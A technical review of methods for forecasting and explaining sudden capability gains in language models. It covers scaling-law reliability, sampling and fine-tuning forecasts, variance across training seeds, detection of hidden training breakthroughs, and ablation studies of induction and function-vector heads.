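Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to tell whether there was a trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply.

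The 39% figure depends on the tasks and the models, so it isn't the chance that any given forecast will work. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it did show a trend in another collection with a wider range.

The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a filtered crawl of the web, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. At the same loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, but the C4 models did better when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because the RedPajama models were trained on code, so they have a low loss on it even if their English is comparatively weak.

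Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) sound much more optimistic in *LLMs on the Line*. From more than 6,000 checkpoints, they concluded that models trained on the same data to the same loss perform about equally well on tasks, even when one is a transformer and the other is a Mamba model, which has no attention. For example, a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, reached a loss of 2.90 on the educational web pages they had trained on. The transformer's average loss on the answers to five tests was 4.04, and the Mamba model's was 3.88.

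Changing the training data had a far larger effect. Another Mamba model, trained on C4, had almost the same average loss on general text as the one trained on educational pages (3.61 against 3.63), but its loss on the answers to MMLU was 5.04, compared with 2.14 for the other model.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the right answer rather than accuracy. Their Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, yet their loss on its answers followed the expected curve. Also, even if models with equal loss get equal scores, the curve relating loss to score may be hard to extrapolate. If every model stays at 25% until its loss falls to 2.2 and then improves sharply, loss fully determines the score, but a forecaster who has only the weaker models can't predict the improvement.

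A real conflict would require models trained on the same data to reach the same loss but get clearly different scores. *Nexus* (2026) reports such a case. Its training method reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the standard optimiser it was built on, but gave better task scores. Other recent results support Mayilvahanan and colleagues. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a new optimiser or architecture shifts the loss on all tokens by roughly the same amount, whereas data from a different source can change which tokens are relatively hard. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs that varied in model size and in how they stretched limited data fell on one curve relating loss to task performance.

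Equal loss on equal data is therefore a good working assumption for conventionally trained models. Forecasters should fit a separate curve for each training corpus and check whether the forecast holds on different validation text.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very small success rates below the threshold. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until *r* answers pass. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

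They then assume that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as −log P = c·N^(−α), which is a straight line on a plot of log(−log P) against log N. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one with 1 billion succeeds once in 1,000. Both would probably score zero on an ordinary test of 100 questions. But −log P is 11.5 for the smaller model and 6.9 for the larger one, which is 0.6 times as much. If each further tenfold increase in size also multiplies −log P by 0.6, the success rate will be 1.6% at 10 billion parameters and 8% at 100 billion.

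Researchers used models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. The most accurate forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a predicted success rate of 5.987% and an actual rate of 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. The least accurate was for guessing films from emoji, with a predicted rate of 0.31% and an actual rate of 0.26%, a relative error of 19%. All four actual rates were below 6%, so the forecasts were tested only on the part of the curve that looks flat, not on a steep rise.

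Anyone repeating this should avoid *r* = 1, because the estimate 1/*K* is then too high on average. A lucky early success raises it so much that, if the true rate is 0.001, the estimate averages about 0.007. With *r* = 2 or more, (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) avoids this bias. PassUntil also needs a way to check answers automatically, and it doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses would far outnumber the rare real successes.

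### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from the observation that a model too weak to do a task from a prompt may manage it after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. More examples let even weaker models rise above chance. They model the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line, and let the threshold depend on the number of examples D:

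score = B + A·max(E(D) − L, 0), where E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Here C is a fitted constant, not compute. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a series of checkpoints from a small model.
2. Fine-tune each of them on several different amounts of task data.
3. Fit both formulas to all the scores together, giving more weight to the smallest amounts of data.
4. Set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

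Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, in units of loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to test how early the method works. The longest successful forecasts reached 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on the maths word problems of GSM8K, but only 1.9 times on a test of common sense and 2.3 times on a test of grammar. Forecasts from even earlier checkpoints missed by more than 0.1. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed even though forecasts from an earlier and a later checkpoint succeeded.

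A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can allow a large error in model size. In a further experiment, they forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A model of that size would have a loss 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 would mean more than doubling the model size. They could not check this forecast because the 70-billion-parameter model was the largest they had in the series.

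### Proxy metrics

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to more and more of the expert's steps. At each token, they record measures such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's five most likely tokens. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 proxy metrics.

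For each task, Patel and colleagues chose the proxy metric that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints, using no later ones. They then forecast the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from pretraining loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy forecast was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on an easy science exam it was off by 4.9 points while the loss forecast was off by 0.1. All the results come from one training run, so they don't show that the method can forecast a larger model's accuracy. On harder reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated the proxies but did not forecast accuracy.

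In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a formula. Its training data came from 144 training runs by other researchers. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run, it forecast the rest with an average error of 2.0 points over 66 tasks. A logistic curve had an error of 3.6 points, even though it used the true losses from later in the run. About 90% of the improvement came from using past scores and a flexible model, and the rest came from using the losses on individual tokens.

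| Method | Source of the forecast | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil, Hu, Liu and colleagues | Models up to 1.5 billion parameters | 1.6 times the size, about 2.6 times the compute | 0.05% to 19% of the success rate |
| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | Checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Under 0.1 in loss |
| Proxy metrics, Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of one run | About 18 times the compute, same run | 0.1 to 6.9 points, average 2.4 |
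| Learned forecaster, Hu, Pan and colleagues | First 20% of a run | Up to 5 times the compute, same run | Average 2.0 points |

The methods can't be ranked by their error columns because they forecast different things. Only the fine-tuning method has forecast when larger models start to score above chance, and only over a short range of compute. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported forecasts for GPT-4 over a 1,000-fold range of compute, but for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

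### How post-training changes the forecast

People mostly use models after post-training, which can differ greatly between two models with the same pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast attainable scores instead of typical ones. They use the scores of thousands of post-trained models to estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They fit this boundary with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest level of a maths benchmark.

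Models without post-training come close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but fall far short of it on maths and instruction-following. A forecast based on these models would therefore be roughly right for MMLU-Pro and much too low for the other two.

The boundary also moves as post-training improves. For models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the maths benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. No law based on pretraining compute could have predicted such a large gain in maths at constant model size.

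Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries by fitting them to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. On four of six tasks, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence by itself, because a boundary too high for any model to cross would also be off by only 2 points. On their other measure, which penalises a boundary for being too high, the boundaries did about a fifth better than a flat one that ignored compute. The researchers compared the two periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the boundaries passed a test on newer models but were not tested on larger ones.

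Models can still differ after the same post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during pretraining. Some had similar pretraining losses but different reasoning scores after fine-tuning, and sometimes the model with the lower loss scored worse. A forecast should state which post-training it assumes and, ideally, use small models that have received it too.

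### Correct forecasts and unknown mechanisms

A forecast can succeed without anyone knowing what changes inside the network. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or just brings out an existing ability, and their formula would fit equally well either way. The proxy metrics have the same limitation, because the procedure selects whichever of the 80 extrapolates best, regardless of why it does.

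This matters most when forecasting beyond the tested range. Suppose a network has two ways to solve a task. With the first, −log P is 6.9 at 1 billion parameters and falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in size. With the second, it is 20 at 1 billion parameters but falls by 70% each time.

| Parameters | Success rate, first mechanism | Success rate, second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.10% | 0.0000002% |
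| 10 billion | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 100 billion | 0.37% | 17% |

Forecasts from models with up to 1 billion parameters would be accurate for the next several larger models, then fail badly. Even 100,000 attempts per question would almost certainly not reveal the second mechanism at 1 billion parameters.

Hu, Liu and colleagues found results that may be of this kind. On five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns in the prompt, success rates rose faster than the team's law predicts. The other three tasks were too hard to get usable estimates from the smallest models. The team also proved that if a task takes a chain of reasoning steps that each follow the law, the curve bends the other way, so a need for many steps can't explain the acceleration. A curve with two competing mechanisms fitted better, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers, and the team calls its test of this idea superficial.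 Establishing a mechanism takes evidence from inside the network or from changes to its training.

### Judging a forecast

Most published "forecasts" are reconstructions, in which researchers hide the larger models' scores from the fit but already know them. This leaves room to try several formulas and keep the one that works. The following rules guard against that and against some other ways to make a forecast look better than it is:

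- The forecaster should fix the task, score, formula and validation text before anyone tests the larger model. The strictest version is a dated public forecast of a model that doesn't exist yet.
- The test should use larger models, not just later checkpoints of the same run. For a claim about a jump, the models in the fit should be at chance and the test models clearly above it.
- The forecast needs an error bar, and someone should check how often the truth falls inside it. For Hu, Pan and colleagues, intervals meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. The error bar should also cover differences between seeds, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that some models of a given size solve reliably and others fail entirely.
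- The report should list every task the forecaster tried, including those that broke the formula. Four successes in four tasks, as in the main test by Snell and colleagues, are compatible at 95% confidence with a method that works only 47% of the time.
- Some of the test models should never gain the ability. Otherwise a method that always predicts a jump will look excellent.
- A simple rival, such as a curve based on compute alone, should get the same data.

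*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) follows most of these rules for a narrow case, the formation of induction heads during training. It uses a warning sign inside the network to forecast the timing for each seed, with an interval. The researchers preregistered a blind test, and they also trained networks in which they had blocked the ability, to count false alarms.

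## Repeating training runs and splitting averages

A plot of an ability against model size usually shows one training run per size, with each point averaged over hundreds or thousands of test questions. This can mislead, because a different seed might have given a different curve, and an average can improve smoothly while the model learns individual skills in sudden steps. Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much the curve varies by chance, and following individual examples through a run shows any sudden steps that the average hides.

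### What one run per size can show

Suppose every training run on some task either fails and scores 2% or succeeds and scores 90%. These two scores are the same for models of every size, but larger models succeed more often.

| Size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.1 | 10.8% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 28.4% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 46.0% | 2% and 90% equally |
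| 4 | 0.7 | 63.6% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 0.9 | 81.2% | 90% |

The mean climbs in equal steps of 17.6 points, while the most common score jumps from 2% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, a 41% chance of seeing at least one model do worse than a smaller one, and a 2% chance of getting the same outcome from all five. The position of the jump also depends partly on chance, so two laboratories that each saw a clean jump would place it between the same two sizes only 29% of the time.

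A few repeats may not be enough to reveal a rare success. At the smallest size, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three seeds fail, in which case the researcher would probably conclude that such models can't learn the task. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 29 seeds. Averaging a few seeds can also mislead. With three seeds at size 3, the mean is 2%, 31%, 61% or 90%, but no single run scores 31% or 61%. Plotting every run as a separate dot is safer.

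### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in small transformers. For each network size, they trained 200 networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers backwards and had hints showing which digits belonged together, which makes it easier to generalise to longer numbers. They also trained 250 networks per size to count from one number to another, on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60.

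At many sizes, the addition networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the mean accuracy and the share of networks above 20% mostly rose gradually. On the counting task, the networks trained with seed 93 showed a sharp jump across sizes, while those trained with seed 205 showed a nearly straight rise. Even with the same seed, a larger network's starting weights have no meaningful relation to a smaller one's, so the runs aren't comparable and each single-seed plot shows just one random draw per size.

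Some networks are too small to succeed at all, which the invented example leaves out. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. On counting, one-layer networks were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but never managed longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues take the smallest size at which any run succeeds as the minimum capacity for the task. This threshold can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. The number of seeds limits how precisely it can be measured, because even if 200 runs in a row fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

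Mean accuracy on the counting task fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Accuracy in the successful runs kept improving with width, so the U shape came from changes in the chance that a run succeeded. Wu and Lo explained U-shaped curves by differences between questions, but random variation between runs can also produce them.

### Eighty versions of one language model

Pretraining a language model 80 times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from two open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They planned 80 seeds per mixture, but some results for the larger model come from only 20.

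When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The larger model already did so at 10%.

The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the right answers instead of accuracy. For the smaller model at 10%, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would produce such a clear split less than once in a thousand samples. The runs' losses on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. On addition, the researchers averaged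 the loss on the worst token of each answer over all answers and again found two groups.

These results challenge both sides of the dispute about metrics. The groups stayed separate under a continuous loss, which suggests that right-or-wrong scoring did not create the split. Some models below the size where the jump appears also had the ability, so the jump does not mark the smallest size at which the ability is possible. The chance of gaining an ability can rise smoothly with size even though each run either gains it or doesn't.

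The evidence from addition is stronger than the evidence from Qwen2.5. All the Qwen2.5 runs at a given size started from the same pretrained weights except in the replaced layers, so they differed mainly in how they relearned to use existing knowledge. Full pretraining runs also differ in what they learn earlier, which could widen the differences between runs, but they have much more data to help them recover from a bad start.

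The models in the failed group also didn't use the answer format, so the experiment measures learning a format more than gaining knowledge. Rescaling the four options' probabilities, as Wu and Lo did, could move the failed runs to about 25% and bring the groups much closer together. The comparison between model sizes is also flawed because the smaller model made two passes over its data and the larger one made five.

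Researchers studying English grammar avoided the shortcut by training small transformers from scratch. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler, wrong one. Among 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. When the researchers varied the data instead of the depth, the mean score jumped from near 0% to about 80%, so the odds of success can also change abruptly.

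### How much ordinary pretraining runs differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found much more stability. It extended Pythia, a public family of language models, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss also spiked during training. Statistics of the weights distinguished these two runs before their scores fell. But reliably predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much training by stopping a bad run.

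Each seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Changing only one may be nearly as informative. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss across five runs was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did.

Runs with similar scores can still give different answers. Agreement between PolyPythias runs was about 0.5 at the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models chose each of four options equally often, a score of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

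Other studies indicate roughly how large a difference between two runs must be to be meaningful. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.2 points on a test with 10,042 questions to 2.2 points on one with 100. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters, so a 2-point gain at that size may be due to chance.

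These results could still hide the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues describe. Van der Wal and colleagues plot the median and the range of the middle half of the runs, and neither would change if two of ten runs failed completely. They also looked for outliers more than two standard deviations from the mean, but this rule would miss three failures in ten runs, because each would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. On four of their eight tests, every model scored close to chance, so the abilities those tests measure may never have appeared. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also used ten seeds for each size of Pythia and found abilities that appear suddenly and at random times.

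Madaan and colleagues stopped their ten runs after 210 billion tokens, when the models were still at 26% on the standard version of MMLU. In a separate run, a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this test and the probability it assigned to the right answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. With only one such run, we can't tell whether the scores would have jumped at the same point with other seeds, or at all.

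Averages over several benchmarks can hide differences between seeds too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average gain stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, but the effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

### Finding sudden drops under a smooth loss curve

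Suppose a network learns 100 skills one after another over 10,000 training steps, taking 100 steps for each. If every skill lowers the average loss by the same amount, the loss falls steadily, even though the network learns each skill suddenly. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against taking a smooth loss curve as evidence that no transition took place.

A researcher who knows which ability to look for can create a score for it. Olsson and others measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. This score changes abruptly while induction heads form, whereas the overall loss shows only a small bump.

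Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that doesn't require choosing an ability in advance. It splits the loss by example and also by direction. A direction here is a way of changing all the weights at once in fixed proportions. Splitting by direction helps because one example may need several skills. To get the tens digit of a sum right, for instance, a network must add two digits and sometimes carry a 1. The procedure, with the settings for a small arithmetic network, is as follows:

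1. Save checkpoints often, here every 20 training steps.
2. Every 200 steps, find the direction in which the loss on a sample of training data curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen. (Mathematically, this is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
3. For each example and direction, estimate how much the movement between two checkpoints changed the example's loss. This is roughly the slope of the loss along the direction times the distance moved, plus a small correction for curvature. If the slope is −3 and the weights move by 0.01, the change is −0.03.
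4. Add up these changes to get a curve for each example along each direction. Discard examples whose loss rose along that direction.
5. For each direction separately, group curves with similar shapes and timing. The clustering program, HDBSCAN, leaves out curves that fit no group.
6. Look for sudden drops in each group, especially at times when the ordinary loss curve is flat.

To date a drop in a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues compare the change after each step t with the change before it, using a short interval Δ:

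[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

They take the step at which this expression is largest as the start of the breakthrough. The sign is worth checking when repeating the method, because for a falling loss the expression is most negative where the drop begins and most positive where the loss levels off.

One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but did not isolate carrying. In the best of these clusters, 51% of the digits involved a carry, hardly more than the 47% or so expected among the tens and hundreds digits of random sums. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% did. The ordinary loss levelled off around step 1,000, and 36% of the POLCA clusters had a breakthrough after that, according to the dating formula.

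They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. For example, one cluster consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

### Ruling out chance clusters

Clustering programs can find groups in noise. The dating formula also returns a step for every curve, even one with no sudden drop, because some step always has the largest value. A late date therefore doesn't by itself show that a curve dropped suddenly, so the researcher should also report what share of the curve's total fall happens within the short interval.

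The carrying result is the best evidence that POLCA finds real skills, because the clustering program had no information about which digits involved a carry. The 97% is somewhat inflated, though, because it comes from the best of many clusters and the researchers chose the clustering settings to get good results on this task.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also repeated the analysis with random directions. Carries still made up 90% of the best cluster, but only 3% of the clusters had a late breakthrough. The carrying examples therefore have a similar learning history along many directions, but the number of late breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of directions. Random directions may miss real drops because they capture little of the learning, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the late breakthroughs are real.

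Several further checks would address chance more directly:

- Shift each example's curve by a random number of steps and cluster again. This keeps the shapes but destroys the shared timing, so clusters that depend on timing should mostly disappear.
- Train the network again with a new seed and count how many pairs of examples that shared a cluster do so again.
- Choose the clustering settings on half of the examples and report results for the other half.
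- Draw random groups of words of the same sizes as the clusters, and count how many also have a simple grammatical description.

### Choosing the number of seeds and checkpoints

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. The figures below use 95% confidence, and the comparison of success rates also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Claim | Seeds | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
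| Models of this size can learn the task | One successful run | Final |
| They succeed less than 10% of the time | 29, all failures | Final, plus some longer runs in case training stopped too early |
| Runs split into two groups | Several dozen (80 to 250 in the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues) | Final |
| The success rate rises from 30% to 50% between two sizes | About 93 per size | Final |
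| Most runs gain the ability suddenly during training | Five, if all five jump | Several during the rise |
| Certain examples improve together | At least two, to see whether the groups recur | Every few dozen steps in a small network |

The gap between two neighbouring checkpoints gives only an upper limit on how long a jump took. Each PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints, saved at the starting weights, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. In earlier models, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, that window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and include only one checkpoint, at step 2,000.

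To avoid saving closely spaced checkpoints throughout training, researchers can train once with widely spaced ones, find where the jump occurs, then restart from the last checkpoint before it and save every few steps. The restart must use the same data order and the saved state of the optimiser, which includes running averages of past gradients. Researchers should locate the jump in each run before averaging across seeds, because if every run jumps suddenly but at a different step, the average curve rises gradually.

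Production models almost never come with such repeats because each run costs too much. Even research groups working with much smaller models often train only once per setting. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and used the computing budget for tuning instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most settings, but cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used only one run per method. Saving closely spaced checkpoints is also impractical for large models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it every 20 steps for 143,000 steps would need about 1,000 terabytes.

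When retraining is impossible, the last few checkpoints of a single run can give a rough idea of the variation between seeds. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The more a benchmark's scores fluctuated between a run's final checkpoints, the more they also varied between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). But this method measures only the spread around one outcome. In the invented example, a failed run could stay at 2% through all its final checkpoints, with no sign that another seed would have scored 90%.

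## Ablating language models and their training

Repeated runs show how reliably an ability appears, but not which part of the network produces it. To find that out, researchers use ablation, which means removing part of a finished model, such as an attention head, or changing the training, for example by leaving out some of the data. Removing a head tests whether the finished network uses it, while changing the training tests whether the network can learn the ability some other way.

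Induction heads are the best-studied example, because they form during a jump in how well models use earlier text. Later ablations with better controls support a much narrower claim than the first experiments, which suggested that these heads explain most of what large language models learn from their prompts.

### Replacing values inside a finished model

The simplest way to remove an attention head is to set its output to zero. This can do more damage than intended, because later layers were trained with the head's usual output. Suppose one number in that output varies between 9 and 11, depending on the text. Zeroing changes it by about 10, to a value the later layers never received in training. If the model then fails, the cause may be the unnatural value rather than the loss of the information the head supplied. Replacing the number with its average, 10, changes it by at most 1 and still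 removes the information.

The effect of this method, mean ablation, depends on which prompts go into the average. If a head encodes the instruction "give the opposite word" and every prompt in the average asks for opposites, the head's output is nearly the same on all of them, so the replacement leaves the instruction intact. The average has to cover many different tasks to remove the instruction.

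Activation patching replaces the output with values copied from a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a replacement as

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with replaced values)

where M is a score such as the probability of the right answer. Copying values from a failed run into a successful one tests whether the model needs the original values. Copying them the other way tests whether they are enough to restore the answer. A stricter test of sufficiency replaces everything outside the proposed mechanism and checks whether the behaviour survives. Few mechanisms pass completely. Barez and colleagues put the typical share of a behaviour's variance that a circuit explains at 60 to 80%.

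### Changing what the model can learn

Training ablations need far more computing power, because each one requires a new training run. The most direct kind removes data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and others trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. The models whose training data excluded documents about a stand-in for dangerous biology did not learn that material, and fine-tuning could not easily teach it to them.

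Removing data also changes what the model does with the rest. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise other people's. The experimenter must either train for fewer steps or replace the removed data with other text, and either choice can affect the result.

A researcher can also change the architecture so that a mechanism is easier or harder to build, or add a penalty to the loss that discourages the mechanism as it forms. These experiments support different claims:

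| Experiment | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|
| Zero a head or replace its output with a mean | This finished model uses the head for this task |
| Patch values from a successful run into a failed one | The values carry information that the rest of the model can use to succeed |
| Remove data | The model does not learn the ability from the remaining data with this training procedure |
| Build a mechanism into the architecture | The ability was waiting for the mechanism, or for something else the change supplies |
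| Penalise a mechanism as it forms | Training does not find an equally good substitute under the penalty |

### Two heads and the sequence A B C A B

An induction head continues the sequence A B C A B with help from a head in an earlier layer. The pair works in three steps:

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of C now carries the mark "preceded by B".
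2. At the second B, the induction head's query looks for a position with that mark and finds C.
3. The induction head copies C from there and raises its probability as the next token.

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, so no head can use the output of another head in its layer.

Activation patching can test each link. Changing the first B to D gives A D C A B, where C is now marked "preceded by D". The induction head finds no match, and the probability of C falls. The researcher then copies the previous-token head's output at the position of C from the original run into this one. If the probability of C recovers, the mark was the missing information. If it doesn't, the model must be using something else, such as a different head that carries the same mark.

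### The jump at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500 of a passage. In models of many sizes, this drop was less than 0.15 before the jump and about 0.4 from then until the end of training. A drop of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

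As the induction heads formed, the models' predictions changed in ways consistent with copying from earlier text. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that this may be when a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The coincidence in timing is also less striking for their largest models, because they had only about 15 checkpoints for those.

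They therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" design, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

new key at position *j* = *w* × key at *j* + (1 − *w*) × key at *j* − 1

The head learns the weight *w*, which lies between 0 and 1. In A B C A B, the key at C now contains some of the key for B, so a single head can attend from the second B to C without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier.

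The one-layer result is evidence against the idea that learning to combine layers was the real cause, since these models have only one layer. It doesn't fully isolate induction, because smeared keys help with any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues also point out that it provides little evidence about whether large models rely on further mechanisms.

Their ablations are stronger evidence, but only for small models, because they did not ablate their full-scale models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training.

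### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but they used a different meaning of in-context learning, known as few-shot learning. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and checked whether it could do the next one.

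They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode what the task is. To find an induction head, they showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that came next the first time. To find a function-vector head, they followed a procedure with three steps:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the worked examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
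3. Insert the average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were related, since in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

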